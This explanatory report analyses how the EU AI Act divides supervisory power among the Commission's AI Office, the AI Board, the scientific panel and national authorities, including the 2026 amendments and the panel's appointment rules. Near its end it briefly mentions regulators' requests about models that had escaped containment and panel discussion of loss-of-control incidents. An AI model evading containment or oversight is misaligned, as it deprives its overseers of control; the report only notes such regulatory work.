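# How the EU AI Act divides power between the AI Office, the AI Board and the scientific panel

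## The three bodies and the law that created them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in all 27 member states and binds companies anywhere in the world that put an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued. The Act does not cover military or national-security systems, or research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

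National regulators enforce most of the Act, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The other two bodies are the AI Board, where each member state has one representative, and a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model. The Commission makes nearly all the binding decisions, so the power of the Board and the panel depends largely on how much they can influence it.

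The EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the current wording, with the changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Systems and models

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, according to the legal definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, part of an unofficial copy of the law.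 *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, names OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

If a recruitment firm buys access to one of these models and builds a CV-screening tool on it, the firm becomes the provider of a system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. They have different duties and, usually, different regulators.

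The Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers mostly by what they are for. Marcelin sets out four tiers, from unacceptable risk (banned outright) through high risk and transparency risk to minimal risk. That approach works poorly for a model with no particular purpose, because its developer cannot list in advance what other companies will build on it. Chapter V of the Act therefore attaches duties to the model itself. Every provider must keep technical documentation, pass information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report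 serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A separate supervisor is also needed because a single model can underlie thousands of products in every member state. If 27 authorities each investigated it, they would repeat one another's work and might reach contradictory results, and few of them could hire people able to test a frontier model. Under Article 64, the Commission instead develops that expertise in one place, the AI Office.

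Member states' progress in carrying out the Act gives this reasoning some support. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. This suggests that 27 separate supervisors would have started late, though it doesn't prove that the Commission will supervise models well.

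Since July 2026, the Commission has also supervised certain AI systems, mainly those built on a model by the model's own developer and those inside very large online platforms.

### How the EU makes a law and fills in the details

The European Commission proposes laws and enforces some of them. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must both agree to a text before it becomes law. The Court of Justice interprets the law and can strike down decisions that break it.

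The AI Act took this route at the usual pace. The Commission published its proposal in 2021, and Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, went much faster. Parliament had already agreed the text with the Council when it adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council's decision followed on 29 June, according to the footnotes of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), and the new rules were in force on 27 July.

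A law of this length still leaves gaps, and Parliament and the Council let the Commission fill them in two ways.

An implementing act sets detailed rules for applying a law. The Commission drafts it, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it. One such act, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, set up the scientific panel. The AI Act also calls for implementing acts on how the Commission evaluates models and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

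A delegated act goes further because it can amend or supplement the law, though only in its non-essential parts. Experts from the member states advise on the draft but do not vote on it. The act then takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. The Commission can use a delegated act to change, for example, the training threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training), above which the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that bring the extra duties.

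The choice of procedure determines who can constrain the Commission. National governments, but not Parliament, vote on the rules for how the panel works. Parliament and the governments in the Council can each veto the Commission's decision on where the threshold lies.

### The Commission and its AI Office

The Commission consists of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, and the civil service that works under them. Parliament must approve the commissioners as a group. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office.

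The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency with its own board. Article 3 defines it as "the Commission's function" of implementing and supervising the Act, and since the 2024 text that definition has included a rule that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. CMS's *EU AI Act*, a 2024 law-firm overview, places it in the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, one of the Commission's ordinary departments. The Office has no legal personality. When Article 92 allows "the AI Office" to evaluate a model, the power legally belongs to the Commission, and a provider that objects must take the Commission to court.

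The AI Office does the work of enforcing the provisions on models, but the authority belongs to the European Commission, a political body that also promotes European industry and negotiates trade. Marcelin writes that the Office has sole authority to enforce these provisions, which is fair only as a description of who does the work.

The arrangement also ties the AI Office's size to the Commission's budget. Under Article 64, the Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. The preamble to the Omnibus adds that the Commission should give it enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. A preamble explains a law but creates no duty by itself, so Parliament can quote this only as a statement of intent when the budget is set.

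### The AI Board

Each national government picks its own representative on the Board for a three-year term, renewable once. One of the representatives chairs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer. The AI Office, which the Board is supposed to advise, attends without a vote but runs the Board's secretariat, calls meetings when the chair asks and prepares the agenda.

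CMS describes the Board's function as purely advisory, and the amended text supports this for models, because its rules on them never require the Commission to get the Board's consent. The Commission must consult the Board before it evaluates a model and when it sets the number of experts on the panel. It must also take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice is adequate. A code of practice is a set of commitments that providers can sign and then rely on to show that they comply with the law. The Board may offer opinions on almost anything else, including the panel's warnings, without being asked.

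The Board is separate from the committee that votes on implementing acts, although governments send people to both. National officials can only give advice on the Board, whereas the Commission has to take their votes in the committee into account.

### The scientific panel

The Commission chooses the panel's members for their technical expertise. They must be independent of any AI provider, and nobody, including the Commission, may give them instructions. The Commission announced the first 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

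The scientific panel's main power is the qualified alert, a reasoned formal warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under the 2025 implementing regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2025), at least a simple majority of the members (31 of 60) must back an alert. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers to look into the matter. The panel cannot open an investigation, give orders to a provider or demand a document. To get information from a provider, it has to persuade the Commission to request it.

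The experts also advise on which models to classify as systemic-risk models and help develop methods for testing them. Member states can call on the experts for help with their own enforcement work. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

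The remaining body is an advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the Board but has no role in decisions about particular models. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), it has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia.

### Who does what

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy divides the work for each act as follows. "Notice" means that the Board learns of a step, and "consultation" means that the Commission must hear the Board's view before taking it.

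| Act | Commission, through the AI Office | AI Board | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Receives the alert and decides whether to follow it up | Notice before the Commission uses its powers; may give an opinion | Decides to send the alert |
| Classification as a systemic-risk model (Articles 51 and 52) | Decides | No set role, apart from an opinion on any alert | May propose it through an alert; advises |
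| Request for information (Article 91) | Decides | Notice | May propose a request |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Decides | Consultation | May prompt one through an alert; members may carry it out |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Decides | Notice | No set role |
| Fine (Article 101) | Decides | Notice "as appropriate" | No set role |

The Board may not be entitled to hear about every information request and corrective measure. The duty to inform it comes from a single sentence in Article 90, in the paragraph on what happens after an alert. That sentence could be read broadly to cover every request and measure, or in context to cover only those that follow an alert. Under the narrower reading, the Commission could act against a provider on its own initiative without telling the Board until much later.

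The Commission must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, which takes some of the provider's time and requires some access. Oddly, it does not have to consult the Board before it requests that a provider withdraw a model from the EU market, the heaviest measure in Article 93. This makes sense for risk-reduction measures, because they require an evaluation first and the Board will already have been consulted. But Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal request, only that the withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate".

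Fines can reach 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The timetable

- 24 January 2024: the Commission adopts the decision that sets up the AI Office.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of model providers start to apply, along with the chapter on the EU-level bodies.
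- 1 June 2026: the Commission appoints the scientific panel.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over models start to apply.

For a year, model providers had legal duties but the Commission could not punish breaches. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applied the chapter on models from August 2025 but delayed the article on fines. The articles on investigations and Article 90, which covers the panel's alert power, began to apply on the Act's general starting date in August 2026. The panel, appointed in June, therefore had to wait two months before it could use that power.

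The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it did not postpone the duties for model providers.

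## Deciding which authority is responsible for a case

The Commission or a national regulator may handle a complaint about an AI product, or each may handle part of it. Article 88 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, and Article 75 covers many of the systems that run on those models. The Omnibus left Article 88 unchanged and rewrote most of Article 75.

An official with a new complaint can ask six questions, in this order:

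1. Does it concern a model or a system? The Commission alone enforces the duties that Chapter V places on model providers. The remaining questions apply only to systems.
2. Does an EU institution provide or use the system? If so, the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises that institution.
3. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? These are services with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office is responsible for such systems, without exceptions.
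4. Did the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on? If not, a national market surveillance authority is responsible.
5. If they did, does the system fall under one of four exceptions? If so, it stays with a national authority. Otherwise it goes to the AI Office.
6. Does the complaint concern the system's provider or its deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it? The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all the others.

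More than one authority can be responsible for the same incident. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the developer may have failed to test the model for that risk, a failure the Commission handles under Chapter V. If the same chatbot doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine, the breach concerns the system rather than the model.

### Asking the Commission to act

A national authority that finds a fault in a general-purpose model cannot order the developer to correct it, because Article 88 gives that power only to the Commission. The authority can only make a request to the AI Office. The Act has three main procedures for such requests, which differ in how firmly they bind the Office.

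| Situation | What the national authority can request | Time limit for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider may have broken its duties (Article 88) | Use of the Commission's powers over models, where necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks | None |
| Missing information about a model blocks an investigation of a high-risk system (Article 75(3)) | Access to that information | 30 days |
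| A system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision may break the Act (Article 75(2a)) | An assessment and, if necessary, enforcement | Four months to announce action or give reasons for refusing |

The 30-day rule gives a national authority the strongest position, although the AI Office still decides which information is relevant. Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office on the evaluation and inform the Board.

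### What the AI Office gained in 2026

The 2024 version of Article 75, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy preserves, already gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" a system whose provider had also developed the model. The new version describes those powers as exclusive, which the 2024 text did not, and extends them to systems and models from different companies in one group. It also adds the platforms and search engines, whatever kind of model they use.

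The AI Office may also have gained authority over high-risk systems. Austria argued during the negotiations that the old article could not cover them, because it concerned "general-purpose" systems and a high-risk product must have a specified purpose. The new heading drops "general-purpose", and the new text clearly covers high-risk systems. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. If such a system needs an outside check before it goes on sale, the AI Office is responsible for the check but must hand the work to an approved testing body.

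The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over all these systems, and new articles cover information requests, inspections, binding commitments and fines. An earlier version of the text left the Commission to define these powers in an implementing act. Estonia objected even to a milder version, under which the Commission would only "further specify" them, because investigative powers and penalties are essential matters that the legislature must settle. The final law sets out the powers in the Act and leaves details such as time limits and access to the case file to implementing acts.

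### The four exceptions

The exceptions apply only where one company or group made both the model and the system:

- Systems related to products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and machinery. The regulator for the product normally supervises the AI in it too.
- Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity.
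- Systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)".
- Systems for the administration of justice, such as one that helps a judge to research the law. The same entry in the Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to influence elections, but the exception does not extend to them.

The third exception has a serious drafting problem because it refers to Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions. That paragraph puts their high-risk systems under the national financial supervisor when those systems are directly connected with a financial service. The rules for police and border systems are in Article 74(8), which requires member states to choose a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Read literally, the exception therefore never applies to a police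 force.

This is probably a mistake, because Parliament and the Council had no reason to name police and border authorities in an exception that could not cover them. Article 75 contains at least one other wrong reference. Its paragraph on national requests cites paragraph 1a for the duty to cooperate, which is in paragraph 1b. A court could correct the error in the exception by looking at its purpose, but until one does, a police force with a system built on its own model could not be sure who supervises it. Few police forces train general-purpose models today, though Austria thought some public bodies of this kind were likely to.

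The word "provided" also limits the exception. If a model developer sells the police a tool that runs on its own model, the developer is the provider, so the exception does not apply. The AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises how the police use the tool.

### What the member states wanted to keep

The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft of 12 February from the member state then chairing the Council's meetings, included only the exceptions for regulated products and critical infrastructure. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects replies from 21 governments. Germany and Estonia called their views preliminary, and France reserved its position on the whole of Article 75. The table compares some of the main requests with the final law.

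| Government | Request | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keep credit scoring and insurance with financial supervisors | Granted for high-risk systems that financial institutions provide |
| Austria | Keep policing, migration, justice, elections and all prohibited practices national | Partly granted; elections and prohibited practices have no exception |
| Netherlands | Limit the AI Office to providers' duties; protect national powers over public benefits, policing, migration and justice | Partly granted; the AI Office also supervises deployers in the provider's group, and public benefits have no exception |
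| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Not granted |
| Ireland | Let the AI Office act on large platforms only if the home country's authority has not | Not granted |
| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns without an invitation | Granted through the request procedure |
| Poland | Involve national authorities when the AI Office examines public-sector systems | Granted; they must assist when it needs access to a public body's data or system |
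| Sweden | Allow national authorities to refuse requests for help under defined conditions | No such right in Article 75 |

The division of responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities remained open until late in the negotiations. A negotiating mandate from the Council of the EU (2026) listed it among five political topics for 28 April, when Parliament, the Council and the Commission met for their second round of talks. The member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). Parliament also shaped the result, so a government's request could match the final law without having caused it.

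### Central or national supervision

The European Union argues in the preamble to the Omnibus that central supervision of these systems makes enforcement more coherent, clear and effective. This is convincing for a chatbot, because much of what it does comes from the model, and a regulator that can examine only the chatbot or only the model may miss the cause of a fault. Split supervision would also bring back the duplicated investigations that central supervision of models is meant to avoid. Germany accepted part of this argument. It wanted the AI Office to oversee large platforms, as well as systems from developers of systemic-risk models unless those systems were in regulated products, and it recognised that this could relieve national authorities.

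It objected that responsibility would depend on who developed the model, when it should depend on how risky the system is. Two equally risky recruitment tools can have different supervisors because one comes from a model developer and the other from a start-up. I see no good answer to this in the final law, which still assigns responsibility based on the developer.

Other governments defended national supervision on different grounds. The Netherlands warned that the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the field where a system operates. Austria argued that supervision of policing, migration and the courts must stay with independent national authorities, and that an EU body could not replace them if it "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". The AI Office is open to that criticism because it is part of the Commission.

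Several governments also expected the AI Office's share of cases to grow. In their comments, the Netherlands and Germany assumed that more organisations would train their own general-purpose models, which would bring their systems under the AI Office. Poland feared instead that a few model developers would come to dominate the market and make most of the systems too. Either trend would move cases from national authorities to the Commission without any change in the law.

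The case for central supervision is weaker for a tool that marks exams or assesses benefit claims, because the harm depends heavily on local rules and on how officials use the results. Yet these tools are not exempt from central supervision. The exceptions mostly cover fields that already had established regulators or that governments regard as core state functions. The lack of an exception matters somewhat less because national authorities supervise most deployers, so a school or benefits office that uses such a tool still answers to an authority in its own country.

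### Four cases

When a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the Commission supervises the model under Article 88 and the AI Office supervises the chatbot under Article 75, so the same body handles both. From 2 December 2026 the Act will ban systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent and lack reasonable safeguards. If the chatbot breaks that ban, a national authority can send the AI Office a request but cannot bring its own case against the developer. A shop that uses the chatbot to answer customers remains under national supervision.

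**A start-up's product on another firm's model.** Suppose a start-up sells an image editor that runs on the same model. A national authority supervises the editor, even if the editor breaks the same ban in the same way. The authority can make the start-up correct or withdraw its product, but must ask the Commission to deal with any fault in the model. If the model developer later buys the start-up, supervision of the editor passes to the AI Office, although the product has not changed.

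Most banks would build a credit-scoring tool on another company's model, so the national financial supervisor is responsible without any need to consider the exceptions. If the bank's own group trained the model, the financial supervisor is still responsible, because of the exception for financial institutions. But that exception covers only high-risk systems, so the AI Office would supervise an ordinary customer-service chatbot built on the bank's own model. If a model developer sells the bank a finished credit-scoring product, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of the product. Ireland had asked the Council to clarify how Articles 74 and 75 fit together for credit scoring.

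Large platforms use recommenders to choose which posts or videos a user sees. If the platform built its recommender, the AI Office is responsible, whether or not the recommender uses a general-purpose model. The preamble to the Omnibus makes the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point, but the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act. Responsibility is split if the platform buys a finished recommender and uses it under the supplier's name. The AI Office then supervises the supplier, but on the wording of Article 75 the platform answers to a national authority, because it is a deployer outside the supplier's group.

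### Gaps and double claims

The Netherlands pointed out that if the AI Office decides not to pursue a case within its exclusive responsibility, national authorities cannot step in, even if they suspect a breach. The final law requires the AI Office to take "utmost account" of a national authority's request and to explain a refusal within four months, but the national authority still cannot act in its place.

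The request must also go through the country's single point of contact, which many governments were late in naming. Any country that still lacks one will have trouble using the procedure.

Incident reports may not reach the country that needs them. Article 75 requires the AI Office to pass a report to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a system causes harm in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform Ireland. Portugal had asked how the reporting rule would work for incidents that call for a national response, and the final wording only partly addresses this.

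Disputes are also likely over which companies belong to the same "undertaking", a word Article 75 uses without defining. Czechia noted that the Act's article on penalties uses the same word for a single offender, and Italy warned that different readings could lead to conflicts between the AI Office and national authorities. EU competition law treats companies under common control as one undertaking. Applying that definition would group an ordinary subsidiary with its parent and prevent the evasion Poland feared, in which a developer sets up a nominally separate company to sell its systems. The definition is harder to apply to a company with a large minority stake in a model developer. If that company sells an assistant that runs on the developer's model, both the AI Office and a national authority could claim the case, or each could leave it to the other.

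Article 75 has no procedure for settling such a dispute, so the courts would have to do it. The question might reach them by two routes, because only the Court of Justice can review the AI Office's decisions, while national courts review those of national authorities.

Two authorities can also both be responsible for a case when it involves a large platform. The exceptions do not apply to these platforms, so if a bank's credit tool is part of a very large online marketplace, Article 75 assigns the provider to the AI Office and Article 74(6) assigns it to the financial supervisor. The word "exclusively" in Article 75 favours the AI Office, but neither article is expressly subject to the other.

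Some overlaps are deliberate. The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, so a privacy regulator can investigate a chatbot that the AI Office is already examining. The Commission may also pursue a platform under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, the authorities should take each other's fines into account and may use information from one procedure in the other only if the company agrees.

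## Appointing the expert panel and keeping it independent

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure fair representation of countries and of women and men when it chooses the members of the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details.

### From open call to appointment

Before each two-year term, the Commission sets the size of the panel and publishes an open call. For the first term, it set the size at the maximum of 60 and took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It announced the experts it had selected on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the deadline.

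Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, along with "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, which the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists:

- tests of what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks
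- misuse, including chemical and biological weapons and mass manipulation
- cyberattacks that use AI
- developers' security against leaks and theft of their models
- risks from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or loss of control
- measurement of the computing power used in training

Applicants could attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. Governments could therefore support a candidate but had no right to nominate one. If two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission had to prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

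Qualified applicants who aren't appointed go on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. If the Commission dismisses a member, it can appoint a replacement from the list and needs a new call only if nobody on it is suitable. Members can serve any number of terms, but a Chair or Vice-Chair can be reappointed to that role only once. The panel recommends both by simple majority and the Commission appoints them. The regulation doesn't state whether the Commission must follow the recommendation. In early November 2026 the Commission was still describing Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës as the members' nominees.

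### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The regulation sets quotas for the 27 member states and for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. Their nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members, which leaves at most 12 seats for people from the rest of the world.

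| Rule | Limit for a panel of 60 | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals of the 30 countries | At least 48 | 49 |
| Nationals of other countries | At most 12 | 11 |
| Countries with at least one member | 30, with exceptions | 29 |
| Members from any one of the 30 countries | At most 3 | 3 each from seven countries |

The Commission can make an exception to the one-per-country rule if no applicant from a country meets the criteria, or if filling that country's seat would prevent "sufficiently comprehensive coverage" of the relevant expertise. Read literally, these exceptions also apply to the maximum of three, because both limits are in the same sentence. But the preamble suggests they don't, because it applies the maximum "in any event". The four-fifths rule has no exception, so the Commission could not appoint a thirteenth outsider even if no European had the skill it needed.

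Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 countries without a member, according to the European Commission's list. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

The members' expertise covers all eight areas in the call. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two Canadians, is among the best-known researchers in machine learning. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome studies disinformation and polarisation online. Alessandro Abate of Oxford works on verifying that automated systems behave as intended. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Those who don't work in universities come from public-sector bodies, independent research organisations or civil society.

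### The dispute over national quotas

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025) criticised the quotas while the Commission was still choosing from what he described as hundreds of applicants. Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament, wrote that national governments had used their vote on the regulation to press for quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He argued that the Commission should use the expertise exception and look for people who had tested models from outside the leading companies. He also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who would do the work, rather than "a panel of retirees".

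The results suggest that the one-per-country rule did less harm than he feared. Sixteen countries have exactly one member, so at most 16 of the 60 seats could have gone to someone who needed the rule to be selected. The real number is probably smaller. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, is Ireland's only member, but the other experts wanted him as Chair.

The four-fifths rule probably made little difference either, since the Commission left one of the 12 seats for outsiders unused. The limit of three experts per country is more likely to have kept out strong candidates. Seven countries reached it, including Germany and France, which have far more AI researchers than most of the others.

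The quotas also apply to nationality, not place of work. According to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, only one of the three Italians, Quattrociocchi, lives and works in Italy; the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. A small country's seat can go to one of its citizens at a leading university abroad, which partly answers Zenner's objection.

One argument for quotas is that the panel needs people who know local conditions. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and an expert who knows a country's language and institutions may be more useful to them than a better-known specialist who doesn't. But an expert who left that country years ago may not have this advantage, which weakens the argument.

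A better argument for geographic balance is that the panel's warnings can lead to action against a model in all 27 member states. Governments may find such a warning easier to accept if the experts don't all come from three or four large countries. The AI Act requires fair geographical representation, so the Commission would have had to consider nationality even without the quotas. The risk is that people come to treat the experts as national delegates. ELLIS described Abate as "Representing Italy", although every member sits in a personal capacity.

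### Ties to AI companies

Article 10 of the regulation bars members from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". That qualification makes the ban less strict, but the ban would be unworkable without it. A university that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a provider, so a total ban could exclude its professors. It could even exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription.

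Although the ban applies only during a member's term, the call for applications extended it back to when candidates applied. Someone who had left a model developer shortly before applying was therefore eligible. A professor whose laboratory received a company's research grant was also eligible if the professor had no contract with the company. An employee of a testing firm might be eligible too, because the firm would hold the contract with the developer.

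Applicants have to declare such interests on a form. It covers jobs, consultancy, research support and advisory roles over the previous five years, including support for the applicant's research institution. Applicants must also declare patents, current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company (or 5% of its voting rights), and the interests of partners, parents and children. An applicant who refuses to complete the form cannot join the panel.

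A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. Commission officials decide whether it creates a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting or voting on certain opinions. Voting restrictions could make it harder for the panel to issue alerts, because an alert needs a majority of all members, so an abstention counts as a vote against.

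The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that officials cannot manage conflicts of this kind and must eliminate them. It wrote that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks, partly to influence regulators indirectly. Citing a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024, it also warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. It said any expert who could not meet this standard should join the advisory forum instead.

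Zenner was more relaxed about links with industry. The best researchers often have them through grants, testing contracts or policy work, and he thought this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. But a current testing contract would probably break Article 10. His test also offers little protection in court, where a provider challenging a fine can focus on the one expert with a conflict and ignore the other 59.

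*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that Article 68 requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for a panel of 60, because the Commission can usually find somebody without a conflict for a given task, but it works only if officials apply the restrictions strictly. The Commission must publish members' CVs and declarations, so outsiders can check their interests, although it asks search engines not to list the forms.

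### Independence from the Commission

Article 68 forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, but the Commission controls most of what they need to do their work.

The panel has no staff of its own. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide its secretariat. The secretariat identifies conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the rules of procedure. It also proposes those rules, which the panel adopts by simple majority with the secretariat's agreement. The experts therefore cannot change how they vote or organise their work without the consent of Commission staff.

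The Commission also decides who works on each task. It can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It must consult the Chair but doesn't need the Chair's approval. If it hires a member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the job would compromise that member's current work for the panel and, if so, reassign the panel work.

Article 7 still allows members to prepare alerts and other tasks "on their own initiative" at any time, even if nobody in the Commission wants the work. This is their strongest protection, but the rules on pay weaken it. The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who spends weeks on an unrequested alert is unpaid, apart from travel and sometimes living expenses. The rule does prevent members from creating paid work for themselves, and a provider would find it easier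 to discredit an alert if the members who wrote it had been paid for it. A small fixed budget for work that the panel chose itself would reduce the problem without paying for each alert.

Under Article 4, the Commission may dismiss members who resign, lose their independence or break confidentiality. The call for applications added a much vaguer ground that is not in the regulation, covering members "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to discussions. A dismissed member could argue that the call cannot add to the grounds in a binding law. The regulation doesn't provide for a hearing or an appeal within the Commission.

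Reappointment may affect the panel's independence more than dismissal does, since the regulation has no criteria for reappointing members. The first terms end in mid-2028, and an expert who wants a second might hesitate to embarrass the AI Office. But most members have university jobs and would lose little income if the Commission dropped them.

So far the panel and the AI Office appear to work closely together. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting on 23 November 2026, the panel's first in person. The Office presented its priorities for scientific advice and invited members to suggest other topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Experts had already contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. This gave them some influence on early enforcement,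 but on a subject where the Office wanted their help. A warning from the panel about a model the Office had decided to leave alone would be a better test of its independence.

### How national authorities ask for help

Under Article 14 of the regulation, a national market surveillance authority can ask for the panel's support. It might do so if it suspects that a start-up's recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants but has nobody who can test the model inside it. The authority must send its request to the AI Office, state the purpose, and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The procedure is only for market surveillance under the AI Act, so a data protection authority investigating a privacy breach under other laws cannot use it.

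The AI Office considers whether the panel has time and whether all member states would still have access to experts. If it accepts the request, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. If the Office refuses, it must give the authority its reasons.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a national authority's request for advice, but the period starts only when the request is complete. If the Office asks for more information, the request counts as incomplete until the authority supplies it. The limit doesn't cover the experts' work. The panel's rules of procedure set that timetable, so an authority can wait a long time for advice even after a quick decision on its request.

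Requests for the panel's help need some filtering. With three people on each task and nobody on two teams, 60 members could handle only 20 requests at once, even if the AI Office wanted no help for itself. But the Office is also the panel's main user, so it decides on requests that compete with its own. The regulation requires it to protect access for all member states but doesn't limit how much of the experts' time it can take.

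The choice of experts may be a bigger problem for national authorities. The call sought specialists in general-purpose AI because the duties for model providers were about to apply. The main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, during the panel's first term. Authorities will then have questions about exam software or credit scoring, which may require different expertise.

### The Lead Scientific Adviser

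The AI Office also has its own Lead Scientific Adviser, who does not head the panel. According to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser is responsible for the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the Office's work, especially model testing. The adviser works inside the Office and helps it make decisions, while panel members advise from outside.

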